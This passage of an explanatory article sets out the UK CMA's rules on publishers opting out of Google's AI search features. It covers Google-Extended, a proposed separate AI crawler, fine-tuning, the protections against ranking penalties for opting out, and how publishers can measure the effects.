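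Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for many sites, had already tried to create a signal of this kind. It gave its customers standard text for robots.txt that states how AI companies may use their content, but the text was only a request unless Google agreed to follow it. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Cloudflare Tries To Give Sites A Way To Block Google AI Overviews*, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said Google knew about the plan but had not said it would comply. Prince suggested that publishers might be able to sue a company that ignored the instructions.

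A wider effort is under way at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. It began nearly two years ago, after long disputes between publishers and the companies that crawl their sites, as Cooper (2026) recounts in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*. The current draft vocabulary, by Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, divides the use of web content into three categories:

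| Category | Label | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Training | `train-ai` | Using content to change the parameters of a generative model |
| AI Use | `ai-use` | Giving content to a generative model as input, unless the user supplies it directly |
| Search | `search` | Selecting content and directing users to it, with a link and any excerpts that help them judge its relevance |

The search category doesn't include AI-written summaries, so a site could write `search=y, ai-use=n` to ask every search engine for roughly what it can ask of Google through the Search generative AI control.

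The categories describe purposes because a ban on AI as a technology would be almost impossible to apply to a search engine. The IETF points out that search engines use AI at many stages, whatever the user sees. Under the draft, a site that allows search also allows the AI processing behind it, including training, as long as the results serve only to find and link to pages. The draft separates a list of links from a written answer, although Google had long cited AI's role throughout Search to defend a single control.

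Unlike in Search Console, under the IETF's approach a refusal takes precedence when two statements about the same content conflict and nothing else resolves them. Under Google's rule, the nearer setting applies, even if it is more permissive. The IETF's approach is safer for a publisher that wants to be sure of staying out, while Google's makes exceptions easier.

Keller and Thomson state that the draft doesn't reflect a consensus of the working group, and even a finished standard would let each company decide whether to follow a site's preferences. Google has at least committed to honoring a choice made in Search Console.

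In October, Google said that it and other AI companies would support a shared robots.txt signal for AI training in 2027 (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control*). It recommended the signal as a way for sites to state their preferences to several companies "in a single step". Publishers had asked for the same advantage in the control over AI answers, but Google has announced no equivalent signal for grounding in Search.

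The CMA says in its Interpretative Notes that if an industry standard emerges, it will consider whether its rule on grounding is still appropriate, taking into account what the standard covers and the burden on Google of following both. This could spare Google from having to maintain two systems indefinitely. It could also give Google a reason to request changes to the rule while the IETF is still debating definitions, although a draft without consensus would be a poor basis for such a request.

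### A separate crawler for AI

Many publishers asked the CMA to go further than improving the setting and make Google use separate crawlers for general search and generative AI. A publisher could then use robots.txt to allow the search crawler and disallow the AI crawler, across the whole site or on particular pages. If the AI crawler requested disallowed pages anyway, the publisher's server could block it and would log the attempt.

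*Google's AI advantage*, published by Cloudflare, welcomes the CMA's proposals as a step in the right direction but calls crawler separation "the only path to a fair Internet". Cloudflare sells tools that detect and block crawlers, so it would gain from a rule that made blocking more useful. But the BBC, DMG Media, Guardian Media Group and the Professional Publishers Association also told the CMA that controls run by Google would be less effective than separate crawlers.

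Much of their case was about trust, because a publisher that opts out through a Search Console setting has to rely on Google to honor it. The BBC and others said this would not give publishers confidence that Google was respecting their choices. They also wanted separate crawlers so that publishers could see how often Google collected their pages for each purpose. Some respondents said separate crawlers would also work better with outside tools and with marketplaces for licensed content.

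Google called the idea of a second crawler an extreme structural remedy that would impose high costs, disrupt Search and bring consumers no tangible benefit. Microsoft, which runs the rival search engine Bing, agreed it would be disproportionate. DMG Media and Guardian Media Group said a second crawler would not add much to the load on their servers. The Association of Online Publishers pointed out that Microsoft and OpenAI already run separate crawlers, and several respondents doubted Google's cost estimates because Google runs more than one crawler.

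The CMA concluded that the two remedies would be about equally effective and that controls would cost less. It replied to the argument about trust that Google's search crawler would still copy pages for the ordinary results, and Google could pass those copies to an AI model inside its own systems. Someone would have to check that it didn't, as with the present control.

This is a strong answer for AI Overviews, which draw on the same index as ordinary search. A log showing that the AI crawler didn't visit a site wouldn't show how Google used the search crawler's copy. Publishers would know more about how their content is collected, but they still couldn't see the use that worries them most. The CMA also decided that the extra crawling data, though potentially useful, wasn't necessary for its aims.

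On cost, the CMA reasoned that a small extra load on each site adds up to a large one across Google's whole index. It also rejected Google's other crawlers as a guide, because they work on a much smaller scale than a second crawler covering the whole web would. According to figures it cited, Googlebot accounted for about half of all web crawling in May 2025, compared with 3.3% for Google's image crawler and 4.3% for its remaining crawlers together. The CMA relied partly on Google's own cost estimates, but treated them only as evidence of broad magnitude. Its own rough check suggested that the duplicated crawling could be enough by itself to decide the comparison.

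The CMA's reply about outside tools and marketplaces is weaker. It accepted that separate crawlers could support them, but said "effective and efficient" controls would achieve its aim anyway. The control Google has released so far has to be set by hand and gives those tools nothing to read. If Google's page-level version is another switch in Search Console, publishers will have good reason to ask the CMA to look at separate crawlers again.

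## The separate control over AI training and the Gemini app

A newspaper that opts out in Search Console stops Google from using its articles in AI search answers. Googlebot still collects the articles for ordinary search, and Google can train its models on the stored copies unless the newspaper also blocks Google-Extended.

Training happens before anyone types a question, so a model trained on the newspaper's archive may draw on that training to write an AI Overview that doesn't link to the newspaper.

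A site that uses only the Search Console setting also remains available to the Gemini app. A reader could ask the app about one of the newspaper's investigations and get an answer that draws on the article, even though Google keeps it out of AI Overviews.

### How Google-Extended works

To withhold a whole site, the owner adds two lines to its robots.txt file:

```
User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /
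```

Google says in its crawler documentation that the entry works only "in a control capacity", so Googlebot requests the same pages as before. A publisher therefore can't tell from its server logs whether Google is following the instruction.

An owner can also withhold only part of a site. Google gives an example that allows one page of an archive and withholds the rest:

```
User-agent: Google-Extended
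Allow: /archive/1Q84
Disallow: /archive/
```

Publishers can control AI training page by page, but Google doesn't yet offer that level of control for its AI search features. A publisher's own software can also update the robots.txt file. Google generally keeps a copy of the file for up to 24 hours, according to *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026), so it should pick up a new rule within about a day. Each subdomain needs its own file, so a rule on example.com doesn't cover blog.example.com.

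Google-Extended uses robots.txt for something the file wasn't designed to do. In an October video, Google explained that the robots.txt standard covers crawling, not how companies use the content (Southern, 2026, *Google's Illyes*). A Google-Extended entry works only because Google has committed to treating it as a permission.

### What the two controls permit together

At the end of 2024, Google's description of Google-Extended mentioned grounding only for Vertex AI. Google rewrote it in April 2025 after feedback from publishers, a change covered in Search Engine Journal's *Google Updates Gemini/Vertex AI User Agent Documentation*. By September 2026, according to Rijo, the crawler documentation listed two uses: training future Gemini models for the Gemini apps and Vertex AI, and grounding answers in those same products.

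That list leaves out the models behind AI Overviews and AI Mode, which Google includes only on the help page for the Search generative AI control. A site owner who read only the crawler documentation could easily conclude that Google-Extended has nothing to do with Search. The help page is probably the better guide, because it matches what Google told the CMA.

Together, the two controls give a site four combinations:

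| Search generative AI control | Google-Extended | AI features in Search | Grounding in the Gemini app and Vertex AI | Training of Gemini models, including those behind AI search answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include | Allowed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Exclude | Allowed | No | Yes | Yes |
| Include | Disallowed | Yes | No | No |
| Exclude | Disallowed | No | No | No |

In all four cases, the site stays in ordinary search results and Google can still use its pages to power Search as a whole.

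A recipe site that wants links from AI Overviews but objects to AI training can stay included in Search Console and disallow Google-Extended. A publisher that thinks AI Overviews reduce its visits but the Gemini app doesn't can exclude its site in Search Console and allow Google-Extended. Many sites will probably end up with the second combination by accident, because their owners changed the Search Console setting and assumed it also covered AI training and the Gemini app.

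News publishers have been slower to refuse Google than OpenAI. Rijo cites a Reuters Institute count from the end of 2023, in which 24% of the most widely used news sites in ten countries blocked what the institute called Google's AI crawler, and 48% blocked OpenAI's. In December 2025, BuzzStream, a company that sells public relations software, found that 46% of 100 leading British and American news sites disallowed Google-Extended and 62% disallowed OpenAI's training crawler. Among the American sites, 58% disallowed Google-Extended, compared with 29% of the British ones.

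The two samples are too different to show how fast refusals have grown, but in both, fewer publishers refused Google than OpenAI. Publishers get far more of their traffic from Google, so some may not want to risk offending it, despite its promises about ranking. Others may not have known what Google-Extended covered.

BuzzStream also found that 92.3% of top news sites that disallowed Google-Extended still appeared as sources in AI answers. This doesn't show that Google ignores the entry, because the figure combines ChatGPT, Gemini, AI Overviews and AI Mode. Of these, Google-Extended controls grounding only in Gemini.

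### Fine-tuning

In January, the CMA proposed letting publishers refuse the use of their content for both training and grounding outside Search, but only for grounding within Search. Publishers objected that Google could then use fine-tuning to bypass a refusal.

If a site that tests running shoes opts out of the AI search features, Google can no longer give the model the site's reviews when someone asks about shoes for flat feet. But Google could fine-tune the model on those reviews beforehand, and the model might then give much the same advice without retrieving anything. The site would lose its links even though the answer still drew on its work. This is a more realistic worry for advice that stays useful for months than for breaking news, which would require Google to keep retraining the model.

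The Financial Times, DMG Media and Yelp were among those that raised this risk in the consultation, according to the CMA. Several publishers added that their content was valuable for fine-tuning, so they needed to be able to withhold it in order to bargain with Google.

Google replied that fine-tuning was unrelated to the concern that AI answers replace visits to websites. The shoe example suggests a connection, at least for some kinds of content. Google also argued that a control over fine-tuning could harm ranking and limit its ability to innovate. It had suggested that it couldn't separate the model behind the AI features from the one used in the rest of Search. DMG Media and Guardian Media Group answered that Google's generative and ranking systems were already separate.

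The CMA sided with the publishers and added the training of AI search features, including fine-tuning, to the requirement. It expected the extra cost to be modest, because Google-Extended already covered other training and Google could build on the same system. It also thought Google's large index and its ability to pay for content would limit any loss of quality. The CMA redacted part of the evidence on cost, so outsiders can't fully check its judgement. But Google later said it didn't expect to need an additional control.

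Google also confirmed that it could keep pages withheld through Google-Extended out of future fine-tuning, but only for models "exclusively used" to generate responses in the AI search features. A model that both writes AI Overviews and helps to rank pages would fall outside that commitment. The requirement in the CMA's formal notice is broader and covers "the models used to generate responses" in those features, whatever else they do. If Google does use a shared model, this wording favours publishers, though the CMA might still have to decide whether the requirement applies.

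### Content already in a model

Disallowing Google-Extended doesn't remove anything a model has already learned. Google told the CMA that it couldn't feasibly take content back out of its search models, and the CMA states in its Interpretative Notes that Google doesn't have to.

How long this matters will depend on how Google builds its next models. If it trains one from scratch, it should leave out the pages of every site that has disallowed Google-Extended by then. If it fine-tunes an existing model instead, what that model learned from a site may carry over. The CMA's rule doesn't require Google to train a new model from scratch.

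Publishers therefore have a reason to decide about training early. A site that leaves AI Overviews next year can expect its pages to disappear from them within days, but it can't undo any training Google has done on its archive in the meantime. A training opt-out covers new articles from the start if it is already in place when they are published.

### Whether Google-Extended had changed by 3 December 2026

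The training rules took effect on 3 December 2026. The CMA expected Google to make "any changes necessary" to Google-Extended by then, but Google doesn't appear to have announced any.

On 2 December, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Search Consolidated Its AI Documentation* that Google had removed its older page on AI features and added a section to its current guide on controlling how content appears in those features. He didn't report a change to Google-Extended. On the older page, Google had described Google-Extended as limiting training and grounding in "some of Google's other systems", which gave site owners little reason to think it covered any part of Search.

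Google may have complied without announcing it, since it could leave the two lines in robots.txt as they are and change which training runs exclude the sites that use them. Site owners wouldn't have to do anything, but they couldn't see the change either. Google has to explain publicly what each control covers, so it would help if the crawler documentation and the help page gave the same list.

### One choice outside Search

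Within Search, a publisher can accept grounding but refuse training by setting the two controls differently. In the Gemini app and Vertex AI, a single entry controls both grounding and training, so a magazine that wants the Gemini app to link to its articles must also let Google train on them.

The BBC, the Financial Times, Guardian Media Group and many others asked the CMA for separate choices over training and grounding. They argued that the two serve different purposes, and that publishers could negotiate better if they could offer or withhold each one.

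Google argued that separate choices would let publishers free-ride by accepting grounding to keep their traffic while refusing the training that makes AI products possible. It added that separate choices would neither benefit consumers nor address the CMA's complaint about Google-Extended, which was that publishers didn't understand how it worked.

The free-riding argument has some force, because a company can't ground answers with a model it had too little material to train. But Google already allows grounding without training in Search, where a site can appear in AI Overviews and disallow Google-Extended. Publishers also give something in return for grounding traffic, since their articles improve the answer and may save the reader a visit to their sites.

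The CMA refused the separate choices but did not adopt Google's argument. Outside Search, it was concerned that Google could use its strength in search to gain an advantage over other AI companies, and that publishers were unsure what Google-Extended did. It had seen no evidence that dividing the control was necessary to address either concern. The decision follows from the CMA's narrow aim, but it leaves publishers in a weaker position in the Gemini app than in Search.

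A publisher can use path rules to allow Google-Extended in one folder and disallow it elsewhere. Google could then ground Gemini answers on the articles in that folder, but it could also train on them.

The shared robots.txt signal that Google plans to support in 2027 could make the lack of separate choices more confusing. The signal is supposed to express a preference about training. But Google's John Mueller, whom Schwartz quotes, said that Google plans to treat it as disallowing Google-Extended unless the site's robots.txt file mentions Google-Extended by name. A site that used the signal to refuse training would then also opt out of grounding in the Gemini app. It could opt back in by specifically allowing Google-Extended, but that would also let Google train on its pages.

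*Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out* (Southern, 2026) reports that Microsoft and OpenAI also plan to honour the signal, though each company is handling it differently. Publishers will need to check what else they are refusing at each company when they use it.

### Getting withheld content by other routes

The CMA's requirement forbids Google from trying to get around a publisher's choice by getting withheld content from other sources, whether for training or grounding. One example in the Interpretative Notes is knowingly paying a third party to crawl the site of a publisher that has opted out.

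The ban depends on what Google knows and intends. Google would clearly break the rule if it hired a company to copy a newspaper that had disallowed Google-Extended. But if Google bought a large collection of web pages for another reason, and the collection happened to include the newspaper's articles, Google could argue that it hadn't tried to circumvent anything.

The CMA also made an exception for open-source datasets. It thinks Google can reasonably get withheld content from them, as long as their creators obtained that content legally. The Financial Times, DMG Media, Guardian Media Group and several trade bodies objected strongly, saying the exception could let Google ignore publishers' opt-outs. Some pointed out that the legality of datasets Google had used was disputed or unclear. Guardian Media Group added that people aren't free to use material for any purpose just because it is publicly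 available. Several of these publishers asked the CMA to bar Google from using any opted-out content from such datasets.

The CMA replied that the ban on circumvention already dealt with the risk. Its requirement applies to content that Google collects by crawling the web for Search, and anyone can use an open-source dataset.

This is a reasonable answer if the aim is to stop Google from using its position in search to get material that its rivals can't. It does much less for a publisher that doesn't want Google to train on its work at all, whether the copy came from Googlebot or from a free download. The condition that the content in datasets must have been obtained legally helps only if someone can apply it. The CMA sets no test for this, and the UK government is still working on its policy on AI and copyright.

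Publishers can partly close this route by blocking the crawlers that build such datasets, such as CCBot, which belongs to Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes free copies of web pages. In BuzzStream's count, 75% of the leading news sites blocked CCBot, far more than disallowed Google-Extended. Blocking CCBot keeps new articles out of Common Crawl's future collections, but anyone who has downloaded an older collection still has the articles in it.

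## Google's promise that opting out does not affect ranking

A newspaper that opts out of AI Overviews still depends on ordinary search listings for readers, so few publishers could risk opting out if it lowered their ranking. Google has promised not to use the opt-out in ranking, and the UK now forbids it to penalise sites that opt out, but neither measure guarantees that a site will keep its position.

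### What Google has promised

In the June post announcing the test, Google said that the control "will not be used as a ranking signal" for search results outside the AI features. On its help page, Google says the control "isn't used as a ranking or inclusion signal affecting other parts of Search".

The help page goes further than the June wording, because an inclusion signal affects whether a page can appear at all, not just where it ranks. This matters most in features with only a few places, such as Top Stories. The June wording alone might not rule out Google leaving a newspaper out of consideration for that row entirely. "Other parts of Search" is also broader than "search results", and probably includes the ordinary article cards in Discover, since the help page treats Discover's AI features as part of Search.

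In both versions, Google promises only that its ranking systems don't use the setting. It could hardly promise that a page will keep its position, because pages move up and down all the time for reasons unrelated to AI.

The promise's literal wording also allows Google to use ranking signals that correlate with the setting. For example, if Google treated frequent links in AI Overviews as a sign that a site was trustworthy, an excluded site would score zero on that signal, even though no ranking system had checked its setting. There is no evidence that Google does this.

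Google makes a separate promise about Google-Extended. According to Shehata, Google says in its crawler documentation that a site that blocks Google-Extended can still appear in Search, and that the choice plays no part in ranking.

### The UK ban on retaliation

Google can reword its help page at any time, but in the UK it is also bound by law. Under paragraph 9 of the Publisher Conduct Requirement, which took effect on 3 December 2026, Google may not try to stop publishers from using the controls or "penalise them for" doing so. The CMA gives downranking as an example, but the ban also covers "otherwise disadvantaging" excluded content relative to content that stays in. The ban applies throughout general search, except inside the AI features.

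This is broader than Google's promise about the Search Console setting. It also protects publishers that use Google-Extended, and it covers pressure on publishers not to opt out.

Paragraph 9 also seems to apply outside the UK. The CMA's notice limits paragraphs 3 to 8, but not paragraph 9, to AI output shown to people in the UK. The CMA explained in its final decision that it added paragraph 9 because publishers might fear that Google would retaliate for a UK opt-out by lowering their rankings elsewhere. If Google punished a British newspaper for opting out by lowering its pages in American results, the newspaper should therefore be able to rely on paragraph 9. No case has yet tested this.

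The CMA's reading of paragraph 9 depends heavily on Google's purpose. In its Interpretative Notes, the CMA says Google should not keep or introduce ranking signals "whose purpose is to downrank" content because the publisher opted out. It applies the same test to changes in how Google displays a listing, including those meant to discourage clicks.

The CMA adds that publishers should not lose features such as snippets by opting out. Otherwise, Google could keep an excluded page's ranking but reduce its listing to a bare title, and the publisher would face the same trade-off that made nosnippet unattractive. Losing the text might also lead Google to show an article less often. Shehata says that Discover heavily suppresses articles without a text preview, although he gives no figures.

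A publisher would find it very hard to prove purpose, because it can see that its pages have fallen in the rankings but not why Google changed a ranking system. The CMA can demand evidence from Google, so the rule probably works better as a basis for regulatory checks than as something a publisher could enforce with its own data.

The CMA also says that Google doesn't breach paragraph 9 by promoting the benefits of appearing in its AI features, or by negotiating an agreement with a publisher about how that publisher uses the controls. Tobitt (2026), in *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out of Google*, reported in July that new deals with Google already prevent publishers from opting out.

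These deals are in some tension with a rule against preventing publishers from opting out. The CMA presumably accepts them because a publisher can refuse or ask for something in return. Google would find the deals much harder to defend if it suggested that a publisher who refused one might fall in the rankings.

### How a page could fall without a breach

The CMA accepts that the controls may have "second order effects" on ranking that Google cannot prevent. These are indirect effects, in which opting out changes something else that then affects the page's rank.

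Suppose the gardening site's page on lawn weeds is third in the ordinary results and also has a link in the AI Overview. The owner opts out in September. Over the winter, people who write about gardens look up weeds, find a rival's page through the AI Overview and link to it from their own sites. Google treats links from other sites as one sign of a useful page, so by spring the rival's page has pushed the gardening site's page down to fourth.

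The page fell in the rankings because its owner opted out. But Google applied the same rules to both pages, and none was meant to punish anyone. On the CMA's reading, this would not be a breach.

Agarwal and Sen, who study how AI Overviews affect publishers, also write that it is unclear how opting out will affect a site's ordinary rank, and that there may be a "reinforcing loop" between appearing in AI Overviews and ranking well. If so, a publisher might have to stay in the AI features to protect its ordinary listings, even if those features sent it few readers.

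This is a conjecture that their research didn't test. Their data give some reason to think the effect is small if it depends on people visiting a page and then linking to it. Links inside AI Overviews supplied only about 8% of all clicks in their study, so an excluded site would miss relatively few such visits. The effect could be larger if people link to pages they have only seen cited, or if they search for a site by name after seeing it in AI answers.

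The earlier example, in which Google counts links in AI Overviews as a sign of trust, would be harder to judge. Google would know that excluded sites would be at a disadvantage, but it could argue that its purpose was to find reliable pages. The CMA would have to decide whether Google's purpose included harm that it foresaw but could say it didn't want.

### Whether refusing training could affect rank

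Google itself described another way that opting out could indirectly affect ranking when it argued against a control that would let publishers withhold content from fine-tuning. It told the CMA that the control could harm publishers where Google used the same models for other Search tasks, such as ranking, because its systems might become worse at judging how relevant the withheld content was.

The Search Console setting alone can't cause this, because it doesn't affect training. Any risk would apply to sites that disallow Google-Extended.

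For example, a running shoe site's reviews might discuss "heel drop", the difference in height between a shoe's heel and toe. A model fine-tuned on those reviews might learn that heel drop matters to people searching for shoes for sore calves. Without that training, the model might miss the connection and rank the reviews too low.

But the model could learn the same thing from other sites about running. Google also ranks new pages every day that none of its models has trained on, so a system can judge a page without having trained on it. The effect is therefore probably small for common subjects. It could be larger for a site with an unusual vocabulary and few competitors, such as a database of rare plant diseases.

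Google argued that its assessment of withheld content could get worse, but this doesn't show that such content would consistently rank lower. A model that interprets a page poorly may overrate it for some searches and underrate it for others.

The CMA answered that the risk to ranking could be reduced and that, in any case, the benefits of the control outweighed its drawbacks. It accepted that Google's models would have to take account of withdrawn content, which could affect quality, but it did not expect a significant effect, partly because Google has a large index and can pay for content.

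This reasoning is more convincing for Search as a whole than for any one site. A large index helps Google keep its results good on average. But if Google paid another publisher for shoe reviews, that wouldn't necessarily help it understand the reviews that the first site had withheld. The CMA was deciding whether the rule was proportionate, so it was reasonable to consider the average effect, but the owner of the shoe site is concerned with the effect on that site.

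Google's commitment on fine-tuning covers models used only to write AI search answers. These models can't lower a site's ranking, whatever they were trained on.

If Google uses the same model for both jobs, it could leave a site's content out and accept some loss of accuracy in ranking, or keep the content in and risk breaking the training rule. If leaving the content out made the site fall a place or two, the CMA would probably treat the fall as a second-order effect. Neither Google nor the CMA has published a measurement of this effect.

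### A good rank below an AI Overview

Rank is a page's place in the order of ordinary results, not how far down the screen it appears. A gardening page could be the first ordinary result before and after its owner opts out, and Google would have kept its promise. But someone on a phone might still have to scroll past a long AI Overview to reach it, and after the opt-out that Overview would no longer link to the site.

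In early 2026, Agarwal and Sen ran a field experiment with more than 1,000 people, using a browser extension to remove AI Overviews from some participants' search results. They found that the loss of clicks to other websites came mainly from searches where the Overview was at the top of the page.

OpenAttribution, which responded to the CMA's consultation, thought Google was unlikely to introduce an explicit ranking penalty for sites that opt out. It was more concerned that AI features were taking up more of the space people see before they scroll. This seems the more realistic worry, because Google would have a lot to lose from an explicit penalty but can make AI Overviews longer without breaking its promise.

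Paragraph 9 is little help here because it prohibits treating excluded content worse than included content, and a long AI Overview pushes down both. Included sites may get a link inside the Overview to make up for this, but sites that opt out give up that link.

### What the fair ranking requirement adds

On 17 June 2026 the CMA imposed a second rule on Google, the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement, which takes effect on 17 December. It covers ordinary results shown to people in the UK. When Google ranks or presents these results, it "shall not take into account" whether a publisher has opted out of the AI search features or of any Google service outside general search, according to the CMA's notice.

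| | Google's promise | Paragraph 9 | Fair ranking requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it rules out | Using the control as a ranking or inclusion signal | Penalising publishers for opting out, or trying to stop them | Taking an opt-out into account when ranking or presenting results |
| Does it depend on purpose? | No | Yes, on the CMA's reading | No |
| Does it apply inside AI features? | No | No | Yes |
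| Where it applies | Worldwide | No stated limit to the UK | Results shown in the UK |
| Start date | June 2026 | 3 December 2026 | 17 December 2026 |

The new wording doesn't require proof of purpose. Suppose Google's engineers noticed that many low-quality sites had opted out and began using the opt-out setting to help identify them. The engineers might not intend to punish anyone, which would make a breach of paragraph 9 harder to show. But they would still be taking the opt-out into account, which the fair ranking requirement forbids.

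Google's promise might also cover a ranking signal based on links in AI Overviews. A site that opted out would have no links there, so giving it a score of zero would penalise it for opting out. Google could argue that the signal counted links and ignored the opt-out setting, but the CMA could reasonably expect Google to treat the score as missing instead of zero.

Ranking sites higher for staying in AI Overviews would have much the same effect as penalising those that leave. Some respondents asked the CMA to state explicitly that Google must not consider whether a publisher has licensed content for AI or chosen to appear in its AI features. The CMA replied in its final decision, *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), that the existing wording was enough. The rule also forbids Google to consider commercial agreements when ranking sites, so although Google may pay a publisher to stay in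 AI Overviews, it can't offer a higher rank as part of the deal.

Some publishers will also be protected inside the AI features, where paragraph 9 doesn't apply. A magazine might disallow Google-Extended, which keeps its articles out of the Gemini app, but stay in AI Overviews for the links. From 17 December, Google must not give the magazine a worse place in AI Overviews because it refused the Gemini app. The CMA's *Fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026), a short summary from August, describes the protected choice more broadly as opting out of the use of content "for Google's AI".

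#### Where Google puts the AI Overview

The fair ranking requirement also applies to where ordinary results appear relative to AI Overviews. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* call for ranking decisions based on objective factors that give users the most relevant, high-quality results. Google can therefore still put an Overview first, but it should not do so just because the Overview is its own product.

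The CMA lists the order of results and features among the things its requirement covers, but not how much space an AI Overview takes up. Several respondents wanted the requirement to cover the design of particular search features, but the CMA said it had seen no new evidence or arguments that justified a wider scope. An Overview that grew from four lines to twenty could push the gardening page off the screen without changing the order of results or features.

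Publishers may learn more about how Google orders its results page. Google told the CMA it was prepared to publish a version of its Fair Wholepage Composition Policy and an explanation of how it presents results fairly within AI Overviews and AI Mode. The policy would be most useful if it explained when an Overview goes above the first ordinary result and what makes Google move it down.

#### Notice and complaints

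Google must give at least 30 business days' notice of ranking changes that publishers can respond to, and 15 for other significant changes that it can explain. It doesn't have to announce small everyday improvements or reveal information that could help people manipulate the results. The notice should help a publisher work out whether its pages dropped in the rankings because it opted out or because of a change that affected everyone.

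The requirement gives less help to a publisher that believes its site has unfairly lost rank. Google must accept feedback about significant changes that may harm a UK market, but the CMA says this process isn't meant for complaints only about one publisher's rank relative to another's. If at least 50 publishers send feedback about the same change within 30 business days, Google must pass the details to the CMA. Sites owned by the same company count separately, so a large newspaper group could supply many of the 50.

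This process works only for changes that publishers know about. If Google introduced a hidden penalty for opting out, it presumably wouldn't announce it, and the affected sites would have no obvious change to complain about.

A small loss of traffic could also be hard to judge. According to the CMA's *Proposed Fair Ranking CR roundtable summary*, a publisher asked whether there were thresholds for discriminatory conduct, because even a slight fall in traffic could seriously hurt a small business. The CMA said it had not set any.

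Google's reports to the regulator may be more revealing. The CMA's *Fair Ranking CR Compliance Reporting Notice* requires Google to explain how it assessed its compliance and to give the methods and results of any audits. An auditor with access to Google's systems could check whether any ranking system receives the opt-out setting, which would test Google's promise more directly than anything an outsider can measure.

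### What a sound test would look like

As of 6 December 2026, nobody appears to have published a controlled test of whether opting out changes a site's ordinary rank. In July, Shehata announced a narrower test, in which NewzDash planned to check whether excluded publishers disappear from Top Stories inside AI Overviews while remaining eligible for the separate Top Stories box. NewzDash doesn't appear to have published a result, and even a clear one would reveal little about ordinary listings.

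There hasn't been much time for a good test, since most owners have had the control for only about three months.

The easiest test is to opt out a whole site and compare its rankings before and after, but Google's frequent changes to its ranking systems can also affect the result. Google's *August 2026 spam update* (2026), for example, ran from 18 to 21 August. If a publisher opted a site out on 17 August and it had fallen two places a week later, the publisher could not tell whether the opt-out or the update was responsible. The broader changes that Google calls core updates cause the same problem.

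A better test would exclude some folders and keep similar ones in. A recipe site with 20 folders could pair each with another of similar age, traffic and subject, then toss a coin to decide which folder in each pair to exclude. The owner would set the chosen folders to "exclude" and the others to "include", so that a later change to the parent setting couldn't affect either group.

The owner would record the rank of each folder's pages for the same list of searches every day, for several weeks before and after the change. All the checks should use the same country and type of device. It is best to leave out the days just after the change, because Google needs time to apply the setting.

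The result is the change in the excluded folders minus the change in the included ones. For example, a core update during the test might produce these invented figures, where a higher number means a lower place on the page:

| | Average rank before | Average rank after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded folders | 6.0 | 7.1 | +1.1 |
| Included folders | 6.2 | 7.2 | +1.0 |

The excluded folders fell by 1.1 places and the included folders fell by 1.0 over the same dates, so opting out can account for only 0.1 of a place, which could easily be chance. The comparison works only if the update affects both groups in much the same way. It would fail if, for example, all the excluded folders contained product reviews, all the included ones contained recipes, and the update was aimed at reviews.

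The number of folders also matters more than the number of pages. Pages in one folder tend to rise and fall together, so two folders with a thousand pages each would give much weaker evidence than 20 folders with a hundred each.

Search Console's overall performance report could mislead the owner because it includes data from the AI features, and that data disappears for a page that opts out. Suppose the report counted a page's link in an AI Overview as position 1, while its ordinary listing was in position 6. After the opt-out, only the ordinary listing would remain, so the page would seem to have dropped five places even though that listing had not moved. The test should therefore record the position of the ordinary listing directly.

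If Google lowered a whole site's ranking because part of it had opted out, comparing folders would show no difference, because the included folders would fall too. Detecting this would require comparing similar sites, some that opted out completely and some that stayed in. Few publishers own enough sites to do this, but a trade body or a company that tracks rankings for many publishers could organise it.

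The timing of any fall in ranking would help to explain it. A sharp drop within days of the opt-out, and a recovery after the owner opted back in, would suggest that Google's ranking systems were using the setting or something closely tied to it. A gap that opened slowly over six months would fit better with an indirect effect, such as other sites linking to rivals. The test would have to run for months, because a two-week version could miss the slower effect.

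## What a site gains and loses by opting out

A site that opts out gives up the visits it gets from links in Google's AI answers. Some of those visitors may still find the site through its ordinary listing, and if the AI answer disappeared, more people would have a reason to click. Search Console now shows owners how many visits they could lose, but they have to estimate how many they might regain, which depends largely on what other sites do.

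### What owners can measure

When Google launched its generative AI reports for Search and Discover on 3 June 2026, they showed only impressions, the number of times Google displayed a link to a site. Owners could break the total down by page, country and date, and in the Search report also by device, but they could not see clicks or queries. A food site might learn that AI answers had shown a link to its lasagne recipe 40,000 times in a month, but not whether anyone had opened it or what people had searched for.

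The CMA wanted publishers to be able to make an informed choice about opting out. In its Interpretative Notes, the CMA says it expects Google to supply impressions, clicks and the click-through rate (the share of impressions that lead to a click), and to give publishers an easy way to identify visitors who came from an AI feature. The deadline was 3 December.

Google began adding clicks and click-through rates for sites worldwide on 1 December, according to *Build your audience and measure performance with new Search updates* (Loew, 2026), a post on the company's blog. Three weeks earlier, Abu-Fadel had reported that Google had not confirmed whether publishers outside the UK would get these figures.

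Google is also introducing query groups, which sort the searches behind a site's AI impressions into topics. According to Schwartz (2026), in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*, Google told site owners that many of these searches are unique, so it can't show them individually and still meet its privacy rules. A newspaper might see that it appeared in answers about mortgage rates, but not see the questions people asked. Query groups still provide more than the CMA's notes call for, since the CMA left out the query information that two news trade bodies had requested.

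Google doesn't appear to have announced a way to identify visitors from AI features. Suppose a newspaper gets 800 visits from ordinary results and 200 from AI answers, and 12 of those 1,000 visitors subscribe. The newspaper would be unwise to give up the AI links if eight of the 12 came from them, but could drop them with little loss if none did. Search Console counts clicks, not subscriptions, and the newspaper's own analytics can't separate the two groups because both arrive as ordinary Google traffic, as Search Engine Journal noted in the summer.

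Google had argued that most publishers could already judge the quality of their visits from Search Console and their own analytics, but the CMA disagreed. It preferred labelled visits to a quality score from Google because publishers would trust their own measurements more and Google wouldn't have to reveal its internal measurements. Labels would also let publishers check a claim in the title of Google's August 2025 post, *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*.

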